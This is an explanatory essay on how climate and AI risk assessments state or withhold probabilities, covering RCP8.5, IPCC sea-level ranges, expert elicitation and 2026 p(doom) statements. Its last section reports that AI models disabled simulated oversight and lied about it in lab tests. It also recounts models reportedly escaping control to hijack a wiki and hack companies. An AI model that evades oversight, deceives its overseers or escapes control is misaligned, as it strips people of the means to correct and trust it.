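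In a 2020 *Nature* article, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the RCP8.5 emissions pathway as the expected outcome. They thought the pathway was becoming less plausible every year, and worried that presenting it this way would make cutting emissions look hopeless. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues disagreed. They pointed out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and defended it as a useful guide to the middle of the century. When Hausfather and Peters objected, Schwalm and colleagues replied that the pathway was neither problematic nor misleading. A close match over 15 years is weak evidence about 2100, since much of the coal boom that makes RCP8.5 extreme comes later. But the exchange shows that experts might have given very different probabilities if asked in 2020.

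In its 2021 assessment of the physical climate, the panel still attached no likelihood to the scenarios, but it noted that the likelihood of very high emissions paths such as RCP8.5 was considered low.

There are good reasons to study an unlikely pathway. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, told E&E News in *The worst case climate scenario is gone* that people buy insurance against the worst outcome, not the likely one. But someone insuring a house still has to know roughly how likely a fire is to judge whether the premium is fair.

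*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much the missing probabilities distorted expectations. SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than the world's current policies do. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress in cutting emissions and the rest to a baseline that was "never particularly likely". By this estimate, anyone who treated SSP5-8.5 as the expected future was about 1°C too pessimistic even when the scenario was new. Hausfather had argued against that use of it for years, and he made the estimate with hindsight about the price of solar power and batteries.

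Politicians later made use of the confusion. In May 2025 the White House issued an executive order on "gold-standard science" that cited the use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science under the previous government. A year later President Donald Trump wrote that the United Nations' top climate committee had "just admitted" that its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that the committee neither created RCP8.5 nor published any such admission. A probability would have helped a little, because forecasters who give an outcome a 5% chance aren't proved wrong when it doesn't happen. But according to E&E News, scientists had said openly for years that the pathway was unlikely, and conservative lawmakers and activists attacked it anyway.

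### The scenarios of 2026

A new set of seven scenarios, which climate modellers will use for the panel's next assessment, prompted the president's post. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower. According to Hausfather, the highest of the new scenarios leads to about 3.3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, compared with 4.6 to 4.9°C for the top scenarios of the three previous generations. The amount of warming still depends on how the climate responds to emissions, and scientists do give odds for that. The 90% range for the new high scenario is 2.6 to 4.4°C.

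Van Vuuren and colleagues also give no probabilities for their emissions scenarios. They note several recent attempts to estimate them, but say that these depend on choices of method and subjective judgements that few in the field share. They say only that every scenario is "plausible", meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they don't give a threshold for negligible. They also acknowledge that some futures may fall outside the range of their scenarios.

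Van Vuuren and colleagues give more guidance on likelihood than the 2000 team did. They designed the highest and lowest scenarios to be near the limits of what is plausible, so they expect people to consider these less likely than the ones in between. They also warn readers not to treat the medium scenario, which keeps policies as they stood in 2025, as the most likely. Users therefore learn something about which scenarios are more likely than others, but not how likely any of them is. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave that question open and, this time, invite other researchers to answer it.

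In September 2026 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the new scenarios in the *New York Times* as "forecasts". Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objected that there were no such forecasts, and that the misuse of RCP8.5 had grown because nobody corrected the early mistakes. Pielke has long criticized the pathway and calls both writers advocates, but he is right that the scenarios are not forecasts. Even Hausfather made this slip, though he understands these scenarios as well as almost anyone and had written three weeks earlier that they carry no probabilities.

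The IPCC has not yet assessed the new scenarios. It says governments agreed the outlines of its next reports in February 2025, and according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, the assessment is expected in 2028 or 2029. The panel still uses its likelihood and confidence scales, and in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues have worked on applying them to research on which climate policies are effective. Judging how well a past policy worked is easier than giving odds on what governments will do next.

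### Who filled the gap, and whether odds would have helped

The scenario team could have given odds, at least for total emissions assuming no new climate policy, but it withheld them. Its members might not have agreed on the odds, and the team no longer existed by the time the dispute became prominent. Other people supplied their own. Schneider and Reilly expected such people to know less than the team, but the difference is less clear than they expected. Wigley and Raper knew a great deal about the climate, though probably less than the scenario team about energy and economics, which the missing odds concerned. Many of the people who treated RCP8.5 as business as usual were also scientists working outside their specialty. Newspapers and politicians certainly knew less, but they mostly told a story about prediction and failure without giving a number.

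An early figure would probably have helped most among those scientists. A researcher studying crops or floods has no strong reason to prefer one emissions path to another, and usually takes the default. If RCP8.5 had come with even a rough probability of 5 or 10%, a referee could have asked why a paper called it business as usual. The figure would have had much less effect on a president who wanted to say the scientists had been wrong.

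## The 2007 sea-level range that left out fast ice loss

The IPCC gave no odds for its emissions scenarios. Its omission on sea level is easier to miss, because its fourth assessment, published in 2007, did give a numerical range for the rise by the end of the century. That range left out fast ice loss, the part of the rise that its authors understood least.

### What the range covered

The IPCC gave a separate range for each of six emissions scenarios, each covering the middle 90% of the model results. The lowest was 18 to 38 cm and the highest 26 to 59 cm, both for the 2090s compared with 1980–1999. People soon combined these into "18 to 59 cm". The IPCC had assessed how likely its temperature ranges were, but said it could not do the same for sea level, partly because of "poorly known uncertainties" in the methods for ice on land.

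Most of the projected rise comes from seawater expanding as it warms, and most of the rest from mountain glaciers. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica hold enough ice to raise the sea by many metres, but they add little to these figures. In the highest scenario, taking the middle of each range, Greenland's surface adds about 7 cm, extra snowfall on Antarctica removes about 8 cm, and faster ice flow adds 3 or 4 cm, for a total of about 2 cm.

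Ice sheets can also lose ice much faster by sliding into the sea. Floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them, and when a shelf breaks up, the glaciers speed up. This happened in early 2002, when a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula disintegrated within weeks. No ice-sheet model of the time could reproduce the break-up or the acceleration that followed. The panel therefore assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003, and left any further change out of its ranges.

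The IPCC disclosed this omission in its summary, where the column heading reads "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In an example below the heading, if the extra ice flow grew in step with global temperature, the tops of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 cm, taking the highest to about 76 cm. The IPCC added that larger values "cannot be excluded", but that it understood the process too poorly to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

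A careful reader had the information needed to avoid a mistake, but few people outside glaciology know what a "rapid dynamical change" is, and 59 cm is much easier to remember than a column heading. The previous assessment, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 cm. The upper end was lower in 2007 mainly because the panel had treated the better-understood uncertainties differently. A reader who compared the two ranges could easily think the danger had shrunk, just when new observations of the ice suggested it might have grown.

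### Why there was no figure for West Antarctica

The West Antarctic ice sheet worried glaciologists most, because it holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and the panel's documents to explain why the 2007 assessment gave no figure for it. In 2001 the panel had agreed that the ice sheet would be stable until 2100, and had given a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it could disintegrate after that. Then parts of it began losing ice relatively quickly. The scientists writing the 2007 assessment could no longer trust the models behind the old consensus, and had no better ones.

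O'Reilly and her co-authors think the new data were the main cause, but that the panel's organisation made agreement harder. The assessment had new writing teams, a new chapter structure and more public attention than before. Nobody they interviewed complained of pressure to agree. They accept that the assessment's writers may have been right not to force a consensus, but point out that these writers could have published the range of competing figures and admitted the disagreement.

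Other teams working on the same assessment did roughly that. For climate sensitivity, the authors showed the full spread of published estimates with their probabilities. Another working group gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and rated its confidence in that range. Experts had already put odds on West Antarctica, too, despite lacking a good model. The IPCC chapter cites a 2002 study by David Vaughan and John Spouge, who surveyed a panel of specialists and arrived at a 5% chance that the ice sheet would be raising the sea by at least a centimetre a year within 200 years.

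Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, also thinks it should have published the full range. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she finds no misconduct, but blames the IPCC for being overconfident in 2001 and for not clearly explaining in 2007 what had changed.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) made the best-known criticism in *The Limits of Consensus*, within months of the assessment. They argued that insisting on consensus draws attention to the outcomes experts expect and hides the unlikely but extreme ones. Policymakers then anchor on the published numbers and judge everything else by its distance from them. In the extracts reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, Oppenheimer and colleagues compare the missing ice processes with ozone chemistry. Assessments from the 1970s onwards relied on models that left out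 certain reactions most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985.

Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the working group responsible for the range, replied with several colleagues in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called several of the critics' statements misleading and, according to Skeptical Science's summary, argued that the panel had openly stated that there was no consensus on how much fast ice loss could add. The panel had indeed said this. Oppenheimer's side answered that it made little sense to highlight projections from models that had just failed to predict what the ice was doing. People can still use a range after being told what it omits, so a panel that can't give an upper bound probably should not print a table with a highest value of 59 cm without saying plainly that this is not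 the upper bound.

The panel came close to conceding this in November 2007, when it published a summary of the whole assessment. Bernstein, Bosch and colleagues (2007), in *Climate Change 2007*, wrote there that the upper values "are not to be considered upper bounds for sea level rise". Britain and three other countries wanted to delete the panel's statement that the faster ice flow of 1993–2003 "could increase or decrease in the future", while Saudi Arabia and India defended it as an accurate account of the uncertainty, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–17 November 2007* (2007). The statement stayed in the summary.

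### Readers, modellers and the Dutch government

Some readers ignored the exclusion. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist and author, used the new range in newspaper columns and a book to argue that sea-level rise was a modest problem. On 7 February 2007 he wrote that the IPCC "fundamentally rejects" a scene in Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* in which a 20-foot rise floods Florida and Shanghai, according to Media Matters (2007). Nothing in the assessment supported 20 feet by 2100, so Lomborg had a point if viewers took the scene to be about this century, but the panel had not rejected high figures in general. In a later column, quoted by Burton, Lomborg contrasted the 18 to 59 cm range with studies that projected a metre or more, and wrote that those "make for better headlines". The range was not evidence against such studies, because it left out fast ice loss, which produced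 much of the difference.

Oppenheimer told Peck (2007), in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that reporters and government officials also took the range "as the full story". He gave no example of an official who built a sea wall too low as a result, so it is hard to say how much practical damage the misreading did.

Scientists published higher figures. One came from the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, in *Science*, a few weeks before the panel's report. He compared temperature and sea level since the late nineteenth century, without modelling the ice, and found that the sea had risen by about 3.4 mm a year for each degree above the pre-industrial temperature. At 3°C of warming, that means about 10 mm a year, or a metre a century. His method gave a rise of 50 to 140 cm between 1990 and 2100 for the range of warming the panel had projected in 2001.

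Such a simple model is attractive because it captures whatever caused the past rise, including processes nobody knows how to simulate. But the ice sheets contributed little to the rise during most of the period Rahmstorf used, so the record can't show how they will behave once they start to slide faster. Other researchers also disputed his statistics.

The glaciologist Tad Pfeffer and his colleagues took a third approach in 2008 and asked how fast glaciers could physically move. They concluded that a rise of 2 metres by 2100 was possible only if every glacier quickly reached extreme speeds, and that about 80 cm was more plausible. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists including Rahmstorf, listed six papers and four broader assessments that allowed for more than a metre. It also mentioned one exception, a 2009 paper whose authors withdrew it after the blog's contributors found numerical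 errors. *Misinterpreting a retraction of rising sea level predictions* (Cook, 2010) describes how a newspaper headline then led some readers to think that scientists no longer expected the sea to rise.

The Dutch had a lot to lose from a wrong upper limit, because much of their country lies below sea level. In 2007 their government set up a Delta Committee to advise on flood protection. The committee asked a group of Dutch and foreign scientists for a plausible upper estimate instead of using the IPCC's range as it stood. The group included Oppenheimer, Vaughan and John Church, who had helped lead the IPCC's 2001 chapter on sea level. In 2008 the committee advised the country to plan for a rise of 65 to 130 cm by 2100, including the sinking of the land.

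The replacement claim therefore holds only in part. Apart from Lomborg and the unnamed reporters and officials, the people who filled the gap knew a great deal. Rahmstorf knew less about glaciers than the glaciologists did, but more about sea level than almost anyone else. The Delta Committee drew on some of the same people who had worked on the IPCC's assessments. It got a number from them by asking how bad things could plausibly get, whereas the IPCC had asked what its authors could agree on. A government with money and expert contacts could do this, but a small coastal town probably could not and was more likely to rely on the published range.

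Some experts may also have had private views that they would not publish. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) recalls that a lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions continued unchecked. He couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in conversations and emails. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) consider West Antarctica a possible case of what they call "erring on the side of least drama", a tendency of scientists to prefer the less alarming conclusion. Hansen was an advocate relying on his impressions. The Brysse paper is not fully independent of the 2007 critique and the 2012 history, because Oppenheimer co-wrote all three.

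### Weighing the answers of ice experts

The panel's next assessment, in 2013, included fast ice flow in its sea-level projections, which were about 60% higher than those of 2007, according to RealClimate (2015). But Oppenheimer told an interviewer that the numbers still came from the informal judgement of a few participants (reproduced in Climate Etc., *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change*, 2016).

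Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, tried a more formal method. They asked ice-sheet specialists for their estimates in a structured elicitation and combined the answers, giving more weight to experts who had shown that they could judge their own uncertainty. The weighting method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, works as follows:

1. Each expert answers a set of test questions from their own field. The organisers know the true answers and the experts don't.
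2. For every question, the expert gives a middle estimate, a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low.
3. The organisers count where the truth fell. For a well-calibrated expert, it should lie outside the low and high values about 10% of the time, and be split evenly above and below the middle estimate.
4. The expert's weight is a calibration score multiplied by a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. An expert with a very poor calibration score can get a weight of zero.
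5. The organisers use the weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose there are 16 test questions. For one expert, the truth falls below the range once, above it once, and within it 14 times, split evenly around the middle estimate. That expert scores about 0.99. A second expert gives ranges that are much too narrow, so the truth falls below the range four times, above it four times, and within it only eight times, again split evenly. That expert scores about 0.001. Unless the second expert receives a huge informativeness score for the narrow ranges, the first will have hundreds of times as much influence on the result.

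For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts and asked separately about two levels of warming by 2100. The table shows how much the experts thought the ice sheets alone would add to sea level by then.

| Elicitation | Middle estimate | Value with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
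| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2019, with 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2019, with 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 178 cm |

All the middle estimates are far above the centimetre or two implied by the 2007 figures. When Bamber and colleagues added thermal expansion and mountain glaciers to the high value for 5°C, the total exceeded 2 metres. They recommended that planners consider a rise of that size.

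The extreme values depend heavily on how the experts' answers are combined. When two researchers in the Netherlands reanalysed the answers from *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013) with a method less sensitive to outliers, the high value fell from 84 to 53 cm. The experts had disagreed strongly with one another and were undecided even on whether the recent ice loss was a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation. Skill on test questions also doesn't guarantee skill on the real one. An expert who knows the limits of their knowledge about last decade's ice may still be wrong about how an ice shelf will behave in 2080.

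Even so, the elicitations turned disagreement into a wide range with stated odds, which the 2007 authors had thought they could not do, and showed where the disagreement came from. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) finds that the largest uncertainty about Antarctic ice flow this century is how well ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. The panel had identified the same uncertainty in 2007.

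### Two projections for one coast

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC published two sets of projections. The first includes only processes in which the panel has at least medium confidence, and gives a "likely" rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under a very high emissions scenario, SSP5-8.5. The second, labelled "low confidence", also draws on the 2019 elicitation and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. For the same scenario, it gives a 17% chance that the rise exceeds 160 cm and a 5% chance that it exceeds about 230 cm. The panel wrote in its summary for policymakers that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100.

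This is much better than the 2007 format, because a reader can now see roughly how much the poorly understood processes could add. But an engineer choosing the height of a barrier now has two projections, and the panel does not state how much weight each deserves, so the engineer has to decide. Suppose the engineer treats the second projection as an ordinary probability distribution and gives it a one in four chance of being right. If the chance of a rise above 160 cm is negligible under the first projection, the overall chance is about 4% (a quarter of 17%). An engineer who gives the second projection a one in two chance will get about 8%.

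The label "low confidence" can also mislead, because a hurried reader may take it to mean that the outcome is improbable. But ignoring the label and planning everything for 2 metres would waste money on structures that will be replaced in thirty years. On the panel's scale, a "likely" range leaves up to a one in three chance that the rise will fall outside it. Willy Aspinall, who co-authored both elicitations, told the University of Bristol that paying attention only to the likely range, as the panel had done in 2013, would probably lead to "a poor evaluation of the true risks".

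Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore have tried to give planners a single range. In work announced in January 2025, they merged the panel's two projections into one distribution and found a 90% chance that the sea would rise by 50 to 190 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. A single range is easier to use, but its upper end depends on how the researchers chose to combine the projections.

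Another 2025 study, by Torbjörn Törnqvist and his colleagues at Tulane University, found that the IPCC's mid-1990s projection of sea-level rise over the next 30 years was close to the actual rise. The panel had projected about 8 cm, and the sea rose by about 9 cm. But it had underestimated the ice sheets' share by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated something else. The close total is therefore little reason to trust projections of ice loss.

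The figures of 160 and 230 cm also depend on the emissions in SSP5-8.5, which the designers of the 2026 scenarios consider implausible. A planner who uses them is relying on both poorly understood ice processes and emissions that few experts now expect. Lower emissions make such a rise less likely but don't rule it out, because nobody knows exactly how much warming would set off a rapid retreat of the ice in West Antarctica.

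## Official AI reports without odds of catastrophe, and the odds the public heard in 2026

Governments now have two scientific assessments of AI, roughly like the IPCC's on climate. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The other comes from a panel of 40 scientists and experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. In 2026, both groups warned of catastrophe without giving odds. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the first and co-chairs the second, also left the probabilities to the reader in his own FAQ on AI catastrophe. The odds widely reported that September came from an AI company employee's reply on social media.

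### Two warnings in words

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, and others find it implausible. The report concludes that loss of control is a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

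The report lists three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must be inclined to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. The report presents a good deal of evidence on the first two. In laboratory tests, for example, models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But the agents of the time lost track of long tasks, and the report concludes that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. It gives no probability for any of the three conditions in later systems.

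For the outlook to 2030, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. If it accelerates, AI matches or beats people at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and don't say which is more likely. Planners had the same problem with the emissions scenarios of 2000, which also came without likelihoods.

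Yet the same chapter quotes other people's probabilities. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024, while superforecasters gave 8%. The lack of odds on where AI progress might lead therefore doesn't reflect a general objection to putting odds on the future, since the chapter includes them for the speed of that progress.

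Disagreement among the contributors may partly explain the lack of odds. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued together that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Geoffrey Hinton was also a senior adviser. It is hard to imagine these three agreeing on a figure, but the writers could have published the spread of their contributors' estimates, as critics wanted the IPCC to do for West Antarctica.

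The omission matters more because, according to Bengio and colleagues, the governments commissioned the assessment so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks. The assessment also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lock in bad policies and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. How long it makes sense to wait depends partly on how likely the harm is in the meantime.

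A stated probability would also have been easier to update. That summer, OpenAI's models coordinated a breakout to reach the software platform Hugging Face and then hijacked a German wiki for two months, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. If the February report had given a figure, its writers could have shown how much these events changed it. They could not revise "uncertain likelihood" in this way, just as President Ford's advisers could not revise "unknown".

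The UN panel published its first findings in July, in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In the executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The summary includes many measurements, such as the United States' 75% share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and one study's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. But the panel does not express the likelihood of catastrophe in this warning, either as a number or as a term from a defined scale like the IPCC's.

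In a statement released with the findings, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). Like "not zero", that is consistent with almost any probability. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high. This implies that she has some idea of how high the risks are and what level would be acceptable, but she stated neither. The panel plans a full report in 2027, so it still has time to ask its members for odds.

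### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no odds. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. All three posts appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

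By the next day Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so the number of people who read it may be far lower. The post contained no probability, so most people who heard "10%" probably got it from Hubinger's reply or the news coverage.

AI researchers had made similar warnings for years, so it is unclear why this one spread so far. Harford suggests that it spread because it came soon after the Hugging Face attack, or perhaps because of the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" in Hubinger's post. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, found the resignation less shocking than the replies. Newport's reaction fits the idea that a number makes a warning more powerful, but Hubinger's reply also differed from Coxon's post in other ways. Hubinger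 was still at the company, ran the relevant research, and admitted that it had no plan.

He also worked for a company that was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios reported that some people saw his post as a blunder and others saw it as marketing. Coxon could answer the charge of marketing, because he left the company two months before any of his shares would have vested. Hubinger and Marks couldn't give that answer. Still, it isn't obvious whether their financial interests favored speaking out. A warning that AI could kill everyone advertises the technology's power, but the admission that "we do not yet have a plan" could worry investors.

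### The same percentages for different events

Reporters soon reported Hubinger's figure alongside older ones, though the figures describe different events. Axios wrote that influential people had echoed his position for years, and cited Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| Speaker | Odds | Event | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon | None, only "could" | AI kills everyone | End of the decade |
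| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Marks | None, only "could" | Extinction or something similarly bad | The next few years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Thirty years in some reports, none in others |
| Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe, not defined further | None |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

The thirty-year deadline for Hinton's estimate comes from Common Dreams, among others. If the risk is the same every year, 10 to 20% over thirty years is about 3.5 to 7% over ten, well below Hubinger's figure. A 10% risk in each decade adds up to 27% over thirty years. The risk is probably not constant, since many researchers expect the danger to come mainly when AI surpasses people. Still, readers need to know the deadlines to see that Hinton and Hubinger might disagree.

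Amodei's figure is even harder to compare because things could go really, really badly without anyone dying, for example if a dictator used AI to stay in power forever. Someone could believe there is a 25% chance of outcomes that bad and a 1% chance of extinction.

Some forecasts are also conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. A reader who agrees but sees only a 5% chance that people will build it that way should put the risk of such a loss of control at no more than 5%.

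Lists of public figures' p(doom) usually leave out these details. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the chance of human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10–25%, Musk at 10–30% and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at "above 0%". Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book on extinction risk, is more careful. It groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, marks those who build or fund the systems, and includes a warning that definitions and deadlines differ. The warning is sensible, but it undermines the main purpose of such a list, comparing the numbers.

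### From "the next decade" to "by 2030"

Shendruk quotes Hubinger's post correctly, but a few paragraphs later describes it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". If the risk is constant over time, 10% over ten years is about 4% by the end of 2030, so her version more than doubles the risk he claimed. She may have read "the next decade" as the rest of the current decade, or combined Hubinger's odds with Coxon's deadline.

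Other writers also mixed up the posts. Axios introduced all three researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", though only Coxon had said so. The headline of Forlini (2026) in Fortune, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented the claim as Coxon's own, when he was reporting what AI developers believe. In a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport wrote that "multiple" employees expected AI might kill billions of people in the next few years, but only Marks had given that timeframe.

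Another Axios article changed the claim without making it more alarming. It reported that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, keeping Hubinger's time frame but leaving out his number.

If people remember the claim as "by 2030", it will look wrong in 2031, even though Hubinger's forecast will have more than five years left.

### The argument about speaking in numbers

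In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that Hubinger had neither in the sense most listeners assume. People hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" and take it for a professional estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, whereas epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic could study populations and compare earlier outbreaks. Gold accepts that private odds can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but he objects to announcing them. He wants researchers to warn the public by explaining how things could go wrong.

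Gold's contrast with epidemiology is weaker than it looks, because the influenza experts of 1976 had earlier pandemics to compare and their odds still differed widely. He also points out that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that Coxon had done only three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. But inexperience can't explain why Hinton, who has studied neural networks for decades, has given a similar figure, although he calls such figures wild guesses.

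Coxon's post is a partial test of Gold's advice. It warned the public without giving a probability, and it led to the headline about everyone dying by 2030. Leaving out the number did not make the public calmer or the coverage more accurate. But the post's most widely shared sentences also left out what Gold most wanted, an explanation of how the disaster would happen.

Gold also endorses a piece by another engineer, Bryan Cantrill, who, according to Gold, thinks it is irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear. That objection applies as much to verbal warnings as to numbers. It also depends on whether the fear is justified, which is the question people were trying to answer by giving a number.

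Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that nobody has measured or calculated anything, so the figure rests on the speaker's reputation, and that averaging many such figures turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She is right about where the numbers come from. But she also claims that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, which is harder to establish. There isn't enough data to prove the estimates either good or worthless, and experts' forecasting record on related questions, such as when AI will reach a given ability, is only indirect evidence.

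Her other complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, and that somebody usually profits from this. She cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, including a fraud in which criminals used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Harford similarly warns that people may neglect nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises while they argue about AI. If attention is limited, this is a real drawback of any talk of extinction, and a vivid story without odds could distract people just as much as one with them.

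Harford is more interested in what people use forecasts for, such as making small talk or seeking attention. He retells the story of an astrologer whose accurate prediction of a death so alarmed King Louis XI of France that the king planned to execute him. Asked to foretell his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, an answer meant to save his life rather than a sincere forecast. Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. The reaction to Hubinger's post supports him, since much of it concerned Hubinger's motives.

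Axios' editors told readers that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but that members of Congress needed to hear them. The editors thought it reckless to ignore insiders who had seen models that the public had not. This is a good argument for letting insiders speak, but it supports the 10% figure only if what they saw inside the laboratories bears on the odds of extinction, and outsiders can't check that.

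The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, founded by Jacob Tsimerman, because he didn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, since the world has a little more than eight billion people. The result is the same whether the total risk is 2% or 50%, so people can accept it even if they are unsure or disagree about p(doom).

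Its weak point is the 0.1%, because nobody knows how to measure such a small change in the odds. If the true reduction were a thousand times smaller, the same calculation would give about eight thousand lives. That might still justify the institute, but it would put it in competition with many ordinary charities. Readers can at least see from the number which assumption the case for the institute depends on, which they couldn't from a statement like "mathematicians might help."

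### What Congress did with the figure

Senator Bernie Sanders was the most prominent politician to take up the warnings. On 9 September he wrote to all senators, pointed to Coxon's post and invited them to a private briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes several sentences of the letter, and none contains a probability. The speakers due to address the briefing for an hour on 16 September were Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan notes that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the schedule. Because the briefing was private, outsiders can't tell whether Hinton repeated his estimate of 10 to 20%.

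Hubinger's number probably did not shape Sanders's policy, because Sanders had announced a plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before the posts, as Walker (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. In the Sanders Senate office's release on the ban, his ally Representative Greg Casar spoke of "potential deadly consequences" and complained that AI is less regulated than the average food truck. The release also mentions AI systems that had escaped human control and hacked other companies. Because these incidents had happened, they were easier to defend in a political argument than any estimate of the odds of extinction.

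Earlier in the year, Sanders had cited Hinton's figure of 10 to 20%. The Kashmir Reader describes a long statement on X in which he paired it with Bengio's remark that the AI race was "playing with fire". A Pekingnology transcript shows the same figure in a question at an event Sanders held with Chinese experts, who were asked whether Hinton was exaggerating. Both times, the number was used as evidence that a famous scientist was worried. Nobody calculated anything from it, and 5%, 30% or Bengio's metaphor would have served the same purpose.

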